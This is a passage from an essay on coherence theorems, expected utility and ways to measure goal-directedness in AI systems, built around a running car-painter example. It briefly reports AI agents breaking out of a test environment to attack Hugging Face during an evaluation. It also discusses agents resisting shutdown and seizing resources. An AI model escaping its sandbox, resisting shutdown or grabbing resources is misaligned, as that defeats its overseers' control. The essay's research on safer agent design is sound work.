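Shah grants that an agent that isn't an expected-utility maximizer will follow a *dominated* strategy, meaning one that is worse than some alternative in a respect the agent cares about and better in none. The philosopher Elliott Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, denies even this. He reviews the theorems cited for the claim and finds that none establishes it. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem doesn't mention dominated strategies. "Dutch book" arguments do involve sure losses, but they constrain only an agent's degrees of belief. The complete class theorem connects undominated policies with expected utility, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive. When a commenter objected to his use of the term "coherence theorem", Thornley answered that no theorem supports the claim, whatever readers call it.

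The philosopher Johan Gustafsson published a book of money-pump arguments for the axioms in 2022. But his arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness, so they don't apply to agents with incomplete preferences.

Completeness requires an agent that prefers neither of two options to be indifferent between them. This can look trivial, because an agent offered *X* or *Y* has to do something even if it favors neither, but Thornley separates indifference from a *preferential gap*, which completeness forbids. The difference shows when one option is slightly improved. If you are indifferent between two pots of ten dollars, adding a dollar to either pot makes you prefer it. If you can't rank a Fabergé egg and your long-lost wedding album, you have a preferential gap when adding a dollar to the egg leaves you just as unable to rank them, as it may well do.

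In the money pump for completeness, the agent starts with the egg and a dollar. It swaps them for the album, since it doesn't strictly prefer what it has, and then swaps the album for the egg alone for the same reason. It has lost a dollar for nothing. But its preferences didn't require it to make both swaps. Thornley suggests that the agent never choose anything strictly worse than an option it has already turned down. Under this policy, once it has given up the egg and the dollar, it will refuse the egg alone and keep the album.

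This policy never makes an agent act against its own preferences if the agent knows which trades are coming. Suppose the agent turned down *A* and must now choose between *B* and *C*. Because it foresaw this choice, it would have given up *A* only if at least one of *B* and *C* was no worse than *A*. The policy could cause trouble only if *B* was worse than *A*, so that the agent had to take *C*, and *C* was worse than *B*. But then, by transitivity of strict preference, *C* would also be worse than *A*, and the agent would not have given up *A*. Such an agent can therefore keep its gaps and lose nothing. Sami Petersen worked out a formal choice rule for these agents in 2023. Adam Bales, in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023), also concluded that the argument from avoiding exploitation to maximizing expected utility fails.

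No assignment of utilities to the egg, the album and the dollar matches this agent's *preferences*, because any two utilities can be compared and the agent's preferences have gaps. This is consistent with the claim that every behavior maximizes some utility function, since the agent's *behavior* still maximizes a trivial one over histories, as the twitching robot's does.

Gaps are attractive to anyone designing a mild agent. Thornley hopes to use them to build agents that don't resist shutdown, because useful agents with complete preferences will often care whether someone presses the off switch. If a painter had a gap between applying one coat and seizing the town's roads, its preferences wouldn't require it to seize the roads to raise its probability of success by 0.04999. But they would permit it to, so the designer still has to add a rule for choosing between the permitted options.

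An agent can also maximize expected utility and still make a dominated choice. *Savage's Axioms Make Dominated Acts Expected Utility Maxima*, a forum post from April 2026, discusses this possibility under the axioms of the statistician Leonard Savage, who derived both an agent's probabilities and its utilities from its preferences. These axioms guarantee only that probabilities add up over finitely many events, so an agent may believe that someone has picked a positive integer *n* and that every particular integer has probability 0. If this agent is offered a free gain of 1/*n* units of utility, accepting makes it better off whatever *n* is. But for any number *N*, the chance that *n* is *N* or less is 0, so the gain is smaller than 1/*N* with probability 1, and its expected value is smaller than 1/*N* too. This holds for every *N*, so the expected gain is 0, and the agent is indifferent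 between accepting and refusing.

*Savage Without Monotonicity* traces the problem to the same ingredients: an event with positive probability that splits into infinitely many pieces of probability 0, and gains that shrink toward zero across the pieces. If the gains come in only finitely many sizes, the smallest one sets a positive minimum for the expected gain, and the problem disappears. The problem probably makes little difference to any machine someone might build, but it makes it harder to present expected utility as simply what you get when you refuse dominated options. Another forum post, from May 2026, states the wider conclusion in its title, *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will doom us all*.

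### Pressure from the inside

In her reply to Shah for AI Impacts, Grace agrees that coherence is compatible with any behavior, but she thinks what matters is how likely each behavior is, and coherence could change that without ruling anything out. She also thinks behavior is the wrong thing to examine. An observer may be able to count a twitching creature as coherent by supposing that it wanted exactly those twitches. But if it twitches because its urges conflict, and it can notice and fix the conflict, it will change.

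She compares two parked cars, each with a couple inside. One couple is happy to sit and talk. The other can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea, so they haven't left. The cars look the same from outside, but we expect the second to drive off eventually.

Her more practical case is an assistant that buys a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 version that adds morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. It now pays $6 and can't use the morning classes it upgraded for. There is some utility function over histories for which this is ideal. But if the assistant really wants its owner to have a good membership and to have money, and weighs the two differently from one comparison to the next, it wastes a dollar a week by its own standards and has a reason to change.

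Grace guesses that an agent with inconsistent preferences would become coherent by tidying up the preferences it already has. If it values a red ball at anywhere from ten to fifteen blue ones, it is more likely to settle on twelve than to start valuing one particular sequence of red and blue balls. Settling on twelve also makes it more effective, because it stops undoing its own work. She therefore thinks coherence usually pushes agents that have something like preferences toward firmer pursuit of goals, and rarely toward aimless behavior such as twitching.

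She doesn't claim to know how strong the push is. Humans still make inconsistent choices between gambles after hundreds of thousands of years of evolution and culture. According to AI Impacts, an agent that reforms itself has to be able to detect the inconsistency, which may lie in a relation among many preferences, and to change its own preferences. The likely losses also have to be big enough to matter to the agent, and it has to respond to them by becoming more consistent rather than by deciding that losing money must be good. An outsider with power over the agent, such as its developer, could push it toward consistency instead, though the developer would mostly be trying to make the agent's preferences match the developer's own.

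Ngo objects that nobody has explained what the "preferences" inside a real agent are. Grace's attempt to define one relies on a tendency to favor certain outcomes across many circumstances, which is itself behavior. Ngo had already tried several ways to define coherence by behavior in his 2019 post, and none worked. If preferences range over histories, every sequence of actions is coherent. If they range over states, indifference between states can explain any behavior. If the agent is also uncertain about the world, some bizarre set of prior beliefs will justify any behavior.

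Ngo compares utility with the health points of video game characters. One can prove theorems about health points, and they have something to do with health, but they wouldn't help anyone design an artificial liver. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, replied that it would still be a great advance to prove that doctors should ration care as if patients had health points. Ngo agreed that this would help with rationing, but said he was worried about people who design AI systems in terms of utilities. Grace's parked cars are still a reason to think that insides matter, but there is no agreed way to tell which car an AI system is like. In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Ronny Fernandez looks for a test in how we best predict a system.

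Shah and Grace disagree less than it first seemed. Both think that an agent that weakly has goals may come under pressure to have them more strongly. Shah doubts the earlier step, from being intelligent to having goals even weakly, and Grace's mechanism operates only after that step.

### What training rewards

Training could supply the missing step. In 2026, Yudkowsky commented under *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* that the objection had missed the original argument. Most reinforcement learning grades an agent on later outcomes. An agent that runs in circles wastes time and gets a lower grade, so training removes that tendency. Even if an agent had an overwhelming preference for histories that contain circular trades, training in almost any environment would remove that preference too, as he says evolution did in animals.

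He cited as evidence an attack by OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026. In his view, agents with arbitrary preferences about each small decision would have been too incoherent to break out of their test environment.

A reply in the same thread divides the argument into a premise, that the agent cares about outcomes, and a further claim, that a highly capable agent that cares about outcomes will seek resources and the rest. Coherence arguments bear only on the further claim. Yudkowsky's point about training is a reason to accept the premise. The person replying thinks it is quite a good reason, and strongly expects by default that powerful AI systems will care almost entirely about outcomes. But this is a prediction about what developers will do, and it could turn out to be false.

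The same commenter offers a counterexample in which teenagers in a classroom play a stock-market game. None of them cares about the pretend money, only about making prices hit numbers they find funny, so the market is full of easy profits that nobody takes. Another commenter objected that the jokers would soon run out of money and leave the trading to players with consistent strategies, so markets push toward coherence even when no one in them wants it. That holds if at least one player wants the money, but not if everyone is joking, because then no one is trying to profit from the jokers' trades.

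A reply to Ngo's 2019 post had made a similar suggestion, which was to group histories together whenever no optimization process around the agent would treat them differently, and to let utility depend only on the group. No such process would treat one random pattern of a robot's twitches differently from another, so no permitted utility function singles out the robot's actual pattern, and the trivial construction fails. The restriction gets its content from what the developers care about or what the training process selects for, because we can't define the groups without knowing this.

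The attack on Hugging Face supports Yudkowsky on one point, because modern training produced agents coherent enough to carry out a break-in. It doesn't show that the agents cared only about outcomes, or that a different grading scheme would have led to the same result.

### Do abler models make more coherent mistakes?

If training pushes models toward consistent goals, the mistakes of more capable models should increasingly point in one direction. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) tests this prediction. It starts from Jascha Sohl-Dickstein's 2023 conjecture that more intelligent entities tend to behave *less* coherently, with actions that fit a single goal less well.

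The method is to ask a model the same thing many times and split its error into two parts, using the identity

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the average answer lies from the right one, and variance is how much the answers scatter around their own average. *Error-incoherence* is the share of the error that comes from variance. Suppose that a car needs two coats of paint, and three painters each do the job many times:

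| Painter | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always applies four coats | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Applies none or four, equally often | 0 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Applies two or four, equally often | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |

The painter that always applies four coats looks like an agent with the wrong goal. The painter that sometimes applies none and sometimes four makes errors that are just as large on average, but they look like accidents.

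In the experiments, variance accounted for a larger share of models' error the longer they spent reasoning and acting. The effect of model size was mixed, though in several settings larger models were more incoherent. In an artificial environment the researchers built to study the question, variance came to dominate the error as models grew.

This counts against the simple view that more capable models are more consistent, but there are two reasons for caution. First, error-incoherence is the proportion of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise even as the model becomes far more reliable. If squared bias falls from 4 to 0.1 while variance falls from 4 to 1, error-incoherence rises from 50% to 91%. Second, the measure has little to do with the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. A model that answers at random because it is indifferent has variance but breaks none of the axioms,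 and one that always makes the same circular trades breaks transitivity with no variance.

### A coherent painter that stops

The axioms allow a mild agent. For example, a painter could assign utility 1 to plans 2 and 3 in the table of five, and 0 to leaving the car alone, building the robot or seizing the roads. Its preferences are complete and transitive, and it ranks lotteries by expected utility. A trader who charges it a penny per swap will collect at most one penny, when it moves from a plan with utility 0 to one with utility 1. After that, it has no reason to pay for anything. Its utility has to depend on more than the color of the car, which the theorem allows.

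Suppose a painter insists on choosing at random, and would pay a penny to toss a coin between plans 2 and 3 rather than settle on either. This preference violates the axioms, because a mixture of two lotteries can't have a higher expected utility than both of them. It also exposes the painter to a money pump. If the coin lands on plan 2, the painter then faces plan 2 for certain, so it will pay another penny to toss again. The painter can avoid this by keeping track of how the plan was chosen. If it treats plan 2 chosen by a coin as a different outcome from plan 2 chosen outright, it tosses once, pays once and starts painting. This is fine individuation again, but here it seems harmless, because a designer may have good reasons for wanting a coin to decide.

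Training threatens such painters' restraint more than the axioms do. If the grade depends only on whether the car ends up pink, training favors the second coat and the check. It will also favor the robot and the roads if the painter ever tries them in training and they work. If the grade also counts paint, time and complaints from neighbors, one coat may score highest, and training will then preserve the painter's restraint. Only experiments on trained systems can settle which of these happens in a real system, because it depends on what the developers grade, what the system gets to try, and how it behaves when it meets an option that wasn't in training.

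## Telling a real goal from a trivial one by simplicity and prediction

A utility function built from a robot's past twitches can't help us predict the next one. But "the mouse wants the cheese" lets us predict where the mouse will go when someone moves the cheese, and it is much shorter than a record of the mouse's movements. Several researchers have built measures on this difference. They count a goal as real to the extent that it predicts or compresses behavior better than a list of the behavior does.

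The idea goes back to the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Someone who takes the *intentional stance* toward a system treats it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and predicts that it will do whatever those beliefs and desires recommend. Dennett thinks we are justified in attributing a goal to a system when doing so helps us predict its behavior. In *Real Patterns* (1991) he put this in terms of compression, saying that a pattern in data is real if the data can be described more efficiently than by copying it point by point.

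*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses examples of systems that can be described by a goal or by a mechanism. Supposing that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, and Newton's laws explain the path without the want. The network that proposes moves in the Go program AlphaGo is at the other extreme. Its mechanical description is a huge list of arbitrary-looking numbers, but "it wants to win at Go" takes six words. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if the room is too cold, start heating" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally short.

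### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues turn the choice of stance into a calculation. A *device* is a system described directly by a rule from inputs to outputs. An *agent* is a system described by a utility function that it tries to maximize. Let *M<sub>d</sub>* be the probability of the observed behavior averaged over all the device descriptions under consideration, and *M<sub>g</sub>* the same for agent descriptions. If both kinds of description start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

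P(agent | behavior) = *M<sub>g</sub>* / (*M<sub>g</sub>* + *M<sub>d</sub>*).

They tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four colored balloons. A device could react only to its last move and to what was in the cell ahead. An agent wanted one of the balloons and usually took a best step toward it. The table gives the negative natural logarithm of the probability that each kind of description assigned to the triangle's moves, in units called *nats*. Lower numbers mean better predictions.

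| What the triangle did | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| Took 66 steps to the blue balloon, when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| Headed for one balloon, then switched to another | 64.49 | 30.30 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 |

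A gap of *d* nats means odds of *e<sup>d</sup>* to 1, so the straight run to the magenta balloon favors "agent" by about 940 to 1. The slow trip to the blue balloon also favors "agent", because the balloon is hard to reach by accident. The goal-switcher counts as an agent only because the model in that row allows a change of goal. If it didn't, the agent score would be 92.14, and "device" would score better.

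The random walk comes out as a device with probability 0.92, which shows only that the device description is the less bad of the two being compared. Both are worse than guessing each of the four moves with probability 1/4, which would have scored 100 × ln 4 = 138.6.

Trivial utility functions can't be selected here because the only candidate goals are the balloons. The general version allows every description, but gives a description of *ℓ* bits a prior weight of 2<sup>−*ℓ*</sup>. A utility function copied from a long table of actions is about as long as the table, so calling the system an agent doesn't make the description any shorter.

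In the general version, any agent can also be described as a device whose program includes a planner. The agent description's advantage is therefore limited to the fixed length of that planner's description, however long we observe the system. Orseau and colleagues suggest a prior that also penalizes computing time, which weakens this limit. But their scheme doesn't count the time agents spend planning, so everything may start to look like an agent. To compensate, they suggest doubling the length penalty on utility functions. These adjustments are reasonable, but they show that the classification depends partly on how the observer counts length and computing time, and Orseau and colleagues do call the resulting probability subjective.

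### Counting policies and counting rewards

Vanessa Kosoy, the researcher who reviewed Shah's post, proposed a different comparison. Her test considers how likely a randomly chosen policy is to score at least as high on a given utility function as the agent does. If that is very unlikely, the agent's success needs explaining. The test then weighs this probability against the complexity of the utility function, so a more complex function needs a lower probability to support it.

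Suppose a painter makes ten yes-or-no decisions, and only one policy in 1,024 does as well as the painter's by some utility function, which is 10 bits of rarity. If the function assigns 1 to exactly this pattern of decisions and the pattern is arbitrary, describing the function also takes about 10 bits, leaving no surplus. If the function instead rewards painting a pink car and takes only 3 bits to describe, the surplus is 7 bits.

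A robot that twitches at every step would still do well on this comparison, because the utility function "1 for always twitching" is short and random policies rarely maximize it. To exclude the robot, we also need to compare the utility function with something like the device hypothesis, which describes behavior directly. The direct description, "always twitch", is just as short as the utility function.

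Some policies are optimal for many more reward functions than others. Xu and Rivera (2024) use this difference to measure goal-directedness in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*. They compare two ways of producing a policy. The first draws a policy at random. The second draws a reward function at random and then finds a near-optimal policy for it. A policy's goal-directedness is its probability under the second method divided by its probability under the first.

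Suppose a painter can stay in the garage forever or drive to a junction and from there settle in either of two towns. The painter is patient enough that only the final resting place matters. A policy specifies one choice at the garage and one at the junction, so there are four policies, each with probability 1/4 under random drawing. If the three resting places get random rewards, each of the two policies that leave the garage is optimal with probability 1/3, and each of the two that stay is optimal with probability 1/6. Dividing these by 1/4 gives ratios of 4/3 for leaving and 2/3 for staying.

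Xu and Rivera found a similar pattern in 10,000 random environments with ten states and four actions each. They found reward-maximizing policies for half of the environments, gave the other half random policies, and trained a classifier to tell the two kinds apart. The most useful clue was whether the policy stayed where it was, followed by how many other states it kept within reach. This makes the measure awkward for judging mildness, because a painter that finishes its coat and then stays home looks less goal-directed than one that keeps its options open, even if both want the pink car equally.

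They also tried a version on the language model LLaMA-2-7B. As stand-ins for *sparse* and *dense* rewards, they trained some copies using the loss on one random word fragment per text and others using the loss on every fragment. A classifier reading the models' internal activations could distinguish the two groups, even on a second set of mathematics problems. This is evidence that the two kinds of training leave different traces, but much weaker evidence about goals, because sparse loss is linked to goal-directedness only by analogy.

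### A mouse that finds the cheese four times in five

*Maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG) follows Dennett more directly. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) use it to measure how much better we can predict a policy by assuming it pursues a given utility function than by guessing at random.

This requires a model of how a pursuer of that function behaves, including an incompetent one. For each level of expected utility that the agent could reach, they take the policy that reaches it while being otherwise as random as possible. With a single decision, this policy chooses an action with probability proportional to exp(*β* × expected utility of the action). The number *β* measures how reliably the agent pursues the utility function: 0 gives random choice, and infinity gives a perfect maximizer. Write *m<sub>β</sub>* for the model policy and *n* for the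 number of available actions. Then

MEG<sub>*U*</sub>(*π*) = max<sub>*β*</sub> E<sub>*π*</sub>[Σ (ln *m<sub>β</sub>*(action) − ln(1/*n*))],

where the sum runs over the agent's decisions and the average is over what the agent actually does.

In their example, a mouse sees cheese to its left or right and moves one way or the other. Getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it −1. Suppose the mouse moves toward the cheese 80% of the time. The best model has *β* = ln 2, which makes moving toward the cheese four times as likely as moving away from it. Its average log-probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing averages ln(1/2) = −0.69, so the mouse's MEG is 0.19 nats. A mouse that always finds the cheese is perfectly predictable, and its MEG is 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69 nats, the maximum for one choice between two directions.

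A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also gets 0.69, because *β* can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues accept this, since consistently missing the cheese is no more likely to be an accident than consistently finding it. They mention that one could add a minus sign in such cases.

### What the painter's score depends on

MEG keeps out trivial utility functions by considering only those defined over target variables that the user picks, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese. If the agent's own actions are among the targets, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, as expected from the trivial construction. MacDermott and colleagues therefore see little point in measuring how goal-directed a language model is toward the text it produces. A utility function that the agent can't influence always gives a score of zero.

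We can apply this restriction to the five ways of painting a car, with the car's color as the target. Agents that always choose the same plan can then score at most ln 5 ≈ 1.61 nats.

| Plan the agent always chooses | MEG toward the car's color |
|---|---|
| 1. Leave the car | 1.61 |
| 2. One coat | 0.12 |
| 3. Two coats and a check | 0.26 |
| 4. Build a robot guard | 0.74 |
| 5. Seize the paint and roads | 1.61 |

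The agent that seizes the roads gets the top score. The agent that leaves the car alone does too, because it reliably avoids a pink car. The one-coat painter scores close to zero because no utility function over color alone singles out one coat.

The one-coat painter could be carefully trading success against effort, so this may not be the distinction we wanted. If each unit of effort subtracts 0.05 from a plan's value, one coat is worth 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90, two coats and a check are worth 0.89, and the other plans are worth less. If the targets include effort as well as color, the one-coat painter's score rises to 1.61.

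Once we include effort as a variable, a utility function over effort alone can single out any plan in the table, because each plan takes a different amount of effort. Including effort therefore allows trivial utility functions again, but the painter may really care about effort, so leaving it out risks missing the painter's goal. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that the score depends on the choice of variables, and say that a low score may mean only that nobody measured the right one. They mention penalizing complicated utility functions as an alternative.

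Their experiments used a 4 by 10 grid with a cliff along the top and a wind that sometimes pushed the agent toward it. As they made a good policy more random, its MEG fell toward zero. When they made the task easier by enlarging the goal area, an optimal policy's MEG for the true reward also fell, because doing well at an easy task is weak evidence of trying. MEG stayed high when the program searched for its own utility function over positions, because the agent always went to the nearest part of the goal area and so looked as if it wanted only those squares.

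Means and ends can also be hard to separate. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent can affect a later result only through certain earlier variables, it appears at least as goal-directed toward those variables as toward the result. An observer can therefore find evidence of a plan for next year without waiting until then, but may mistake a step in the plan for its purpose.

### Rational, indifferent, or exactly wrong

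All these measures depend on an assumption about how goals lead to behavior. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows what happens without such an assumption when we try to learn what people want from what they do. People make systematic mistakes, so we have to infer a reward function *R* together with a *planner* *p*, which turns a reward function into a policy and includes all of the person's biases. A pair (*p*, *R*) fits a policy *π* if *p*(*R*) = *π*.

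Far too many pairs of planner and reward function fit a person's behavior. For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward, even if the planner simply ignores the reward. More data doesn't help, since many pairs would still fit even if the learner knew what the person would do in every state. A helper that has to act without knowing the reward function can do very badly. For any policy it follows, some reward function makes its shortfall at least half of the worst shortfall possible.

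The obvious remedy is to prefer the simplest pair. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of the thing. They then present three degenerate pairs that fit any policy *π*. For the one-coat painter, they are:

- An indifferent painter. The reward is zero everywhere, and the planner outputs "one coat, then home" whatever the reward is.
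- A perfectly rational painter. The planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for what the painter does and 0 for anything else.
- A perfectly irrational painter. The planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for what the painter does and 0 for anything else.

Each of the three degenerate pairs is at most slightly more complex than the simplest pair that fits. This is because running the simplest pair's planner on its reward gives *π*, and a few more lines of code turn *π* into any of the degenerate pairs.

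A fourth pair shows that simplicity can't even determine whether the painter likes pink cars. For any planner *p*, define −*p* as the planner that reverses the reward before using it. Then (−*p*, −*R*) gives the same behavior as (*p*, *R*), and the two minus signs add almost nothing to the length of the description. The explanation that the painter wants a pink car and pursues it sensibly is therefore about as simple as the explanation that the painter hates pink cars and always acts against that preference. The same ambiguity is why the cheese-avoiding mouse can score 0.69.

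Armstrong and Mindermann give reasons to think that the true pair is more complex than the degenerate ones, but they only conjecture it. A reasonable account of a person would have to specify how strong each bias is and when it operates. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, and one person's judgment can depend on the order of the questions. A particular division of behavior into wants and mistakes therefore seems to contain information that the behavior doesn't. But the negated pair is a problem even if the conjecture is false.

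Complexity depends on the programming language, and the true pair is the simplest in a language that represents it with a single symbol. Armstrong and Mindermann agree, but such a language would have the answer built in. Counting running time as well as program length doesn't solve the problem. The indifferent painter takes no longer to run than the policy, and they argue that the other two can be made nearly as fast if planners can read the code of the reward function. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex wouldn't help either, because a degenerate pair can spread its complexity between the two.

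I think a better reply is to look at the shortest program for *π*. If a painter's behavior is complicated and the shortest way to generate it is to search for plans that make cars pink, then the "indifferent" planner contains that search too, labeled differently. We would still find something goal-like by compressing the behavior. We couldn't tell what the painter wants without deciding which part of the program counts as the reward and with which sign, but we would know that this painter is unlike the twitching robot.

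Armstrong and Mindermann recommend adding *normative assumptions* about what counts as approximately rational or which rewards are plausible. People must share some of these assumptions, because they often agree about what others want. Orseau and colleagues make one when they assume that agents usually take a best action, and MEG's model of the mouse is another. These assumptions make the results usable, but the results could be wrong for a system whose mistakes follow some other pattern.

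They also suggest looking at the algorithm. In their example, Alice calls a bet in a poker game against Bob. In one version, she estimates from the cards that she will probably win, and she wants the money. In the other, she judges from Bob's manner that he will probably win, and she wants to flatter him. Her action is the same in both versions, but the rewards are exact opposites. We could tell which Alice we have by reading her algorithm, provided that its parts mean what they appear to mean.

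### Do language models use what they can do?

With a language model we can avoid some of the guessing by giving it a goal. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities for a given goal. Their measure is

(actual performance − random performance) / (performance at full use of capabilities − random performance).

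If a random tower of blocks would be 15 cm high and a model could build one 18 cm high with its full abilities, it scores 2/3 for building one 17 cm high. A model with weak abilities can still score 1 if it uses them fully.

Researchers estimated what a model could do by testing it on the parts of each task separately, then simulating how well it would do on the whole task if it performed each part equally well there. The tasks used three to five virtual blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. In one task, the model had to build the highest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure the blocks as often as it liked, but each measurement had a random error of about 10%. In other tasks, it had to plan two towers of nearly equal height, or build them despite random changes to its actions and distracting passages from Wikipedia.

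They ran eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, 30 times in each setting, in March and April 2025. Most were not fully goal-directed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and built a poor tower anyway. A system prompt telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped, but didn't make it fully goal-directed.

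The ranking of models stayed roughly the same across tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something about the model and not just the task. But the score covers only the goal in the prompt. Developers may have trained these models to be brief or to finish promptly, and a model pursuing those aims would measure less. The models are also well behind today's. More recently, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) found that an agent was sensitive to a task's difficulty and to irrelevant cues that resembled goals, but robust to changes that left the difficulty the same.

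Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave their models no goal and tried to find the utilities the models already had. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid striking the Earth, and asked 23 models which of two they would prefer. The models had to answer "A" or "B". For each model, the researchers then fitted a utility with mean *μ* and variance *σ*² to every outcome, so that the probability of preferring *x* to *y* is

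Φ((*μ<sub>x</sub>* − *μ<sub>y</sub>*) / √(*σ<sub>x</sub>*² + *σ<sub>y</sub>*²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

The utility function is nontrivial because it has only 1,000 fitted numbers for 124,750 pairs of outcomes, and most patterns of choice don't fit at all. Tossing a coin for each pair would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples, whereas the largest models produced one in under 1%. The fitted utilities also seem to predict choices in the same format, and their accuracy on test comparisons rose steadily with model size.

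The fitted utilities predict choices less well in other formats. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire in a particular museum, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility somewhat more than 60% of the time. The utilities also implied that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, though Mazeika and colleagues note that a model may deny such a preference if asked outright. They read the mismatch as evidence of a hidden value, but a critic could equally count the denial as a choice that the utilities failed to predict.

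The format also makes the preferences look more complete than they may be, because a model that must answer "A" or "B" can't report that it finds two outcomes incomparable. The researchers asked each question in both orders and combined the answers, which is sensible but makes a model that always picks the first option look indifferent between the outcomes. Finally, a model that prefers a described outcome may do nothing to bring it about.

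GPT-4o's utilities stayed similar when the researchers changed the language, wording or labels of the questions, or put them after long stretches of computer code. Larger models also tended to value intermediate situations according to where they were likely to lead, and this fit got much worse when the stated probabilities were unrealistic. So the models' answers contain real structure, but a list of stated preferences can't show whether that structure guides what the models do as agents.

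### The noisy road-seizer

Even if all these problems were solved and we had a reliable score for how strongly an agent aims at a pink car, a low score wouldn't show that the agent is mild. A painter that seizes the town's roads 60% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other four plans at random has an MEG toward the car's color of only 0.04 nats, a third of the score of the painter that always applies one coat. The 10% of cases in which it leaves the car alone make it seem to hardly care about pink.

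The ordinary painter from the last column of the five-plan table scores even lower, about 0.001, and seizes the roads in one job out of ten thousand. An agent that picks among the five plans with equal probability scores exactly 0 and seizes the roads in one job out of five.

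## Satisficers, quantilizers and cost-counting agents written as maximizers

The designer of a mild agent wrote its decision rule, so they don't have to infer its objective from its behavior. For each of the best-known rules, we can work out which quantity the agent's choice maximizes and check whether that quantity is an expected utility. Below, *U*(*a*) is the probability that plan *a* leaves the car pink, *b*(*a*) is the plan's base probability, and *P*(*a*) is the probability that the agent takes it.

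### A satisficer with a threshold of 0.95

Herbert Simon described satisficing in the 1950s as a way for people with limited information and computing power to make decisions. A satisficer goes through its options in some order and takes the first one that reaches its threshold. With a threshold of 0.95, plans 2 to 5 in the table of five all pass, so which one it picks depends on the order. A painter that starts with plans that use few resources applies one coat, while one that starts with the most certain plans seizes the roads.

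The satisficer maximizes a utility function that assigns 1 to each of plans 2 to 5 and 0 to leaving the car alone. But an agent that always seizes the roads maximizes this function too. The function leaves out the search order, which was the only thing that determined whether the satisficer used the paintbrush or seized the roads.

The satisficer can also be written as maximizing min(expected utility, 0.95), which gives plans 2 to 5 the same score of 0.95. This cap applies after averaging over outcomes, whereas the earlier cap of 1/2, which made no difference to the maximizer, applied to the utility of each outcome.

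This quantity isn't an expected utility, because it violates the independence axiom. The satisficer strictly prefers one coat to leaving the car alone. If we mix a 0.96 chance of plan 5 into both options, the probabilities of success become about 0.998 and 0.960. Both are above the threshold, so the agent no longer prefers either, although under independence it should still prefer the mixture with one coat.

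Satisficers that learn from experience can have stranger objectives. Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi (2026), in *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, study a rule for an agent that chooses repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs. The agent scores each option by

(share of past trials spent on it) × (its average reward − *S*),

where *S* is the threshold, and then takes the option with the highest score. Suppose a painter has used brand A for 80 of its last 100 jobs, with a success rate of 0.7, and brand B for the other 20, with a success rate of 0.9. If *S* is 0.6, brand A scores 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 and brand B scores 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, so the painter stays with the familiar brand although the other has done better. If *S* is 0.95, the scores are −0.20 and −0.01, and the painter switches.

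So this satisficer maximizes a quantity at every step, but that quantity includes its own record of past choices. When its threshold *S* lies between the best option's true average and the second best's, only the best option qualifies, and satisficing becomes the same as optimizing. A painter with a threshold of 0.9995 would have to seize the roads. Shinriki and colleagues found that when no option reaches *S*, the agent never settles on one and keeps returning to what it has tried least. For a car painter, the least-tried plans are the robot and the roads, so an unreachable threshold is dangerous too. In Shinriki and colleagues' simulations, adjusting the threshold based on the evidence reduced the losses.

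### Aiming for a number

A satisficer is allowed to overshoot its target. SatisfIA, a research project led by the mathematician Jobst Heitzig, designs agents that try to avoid overshooting. The user gives such an agent an *aspiration*, which in the simplest case is a target for the expected value of some quantity, or an interval that the expected value must fall into. If the top of the interval is the highest value the agent could reach, the agent is a kind of satisficer.

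With an interval from 0.94 to 0.96, painting one coat is the only single plan that qualifies. But the aspiration applies to the average, so a painter that seizes the roads with probability 0.95 and otherwise leaves the car alone also meets it, with an average of 0.94999. SatisfIA gives the example of an agent that must restore the Earth's average temperature to its pre-industrial level and tosses a weighted coin to choose between causing an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect.

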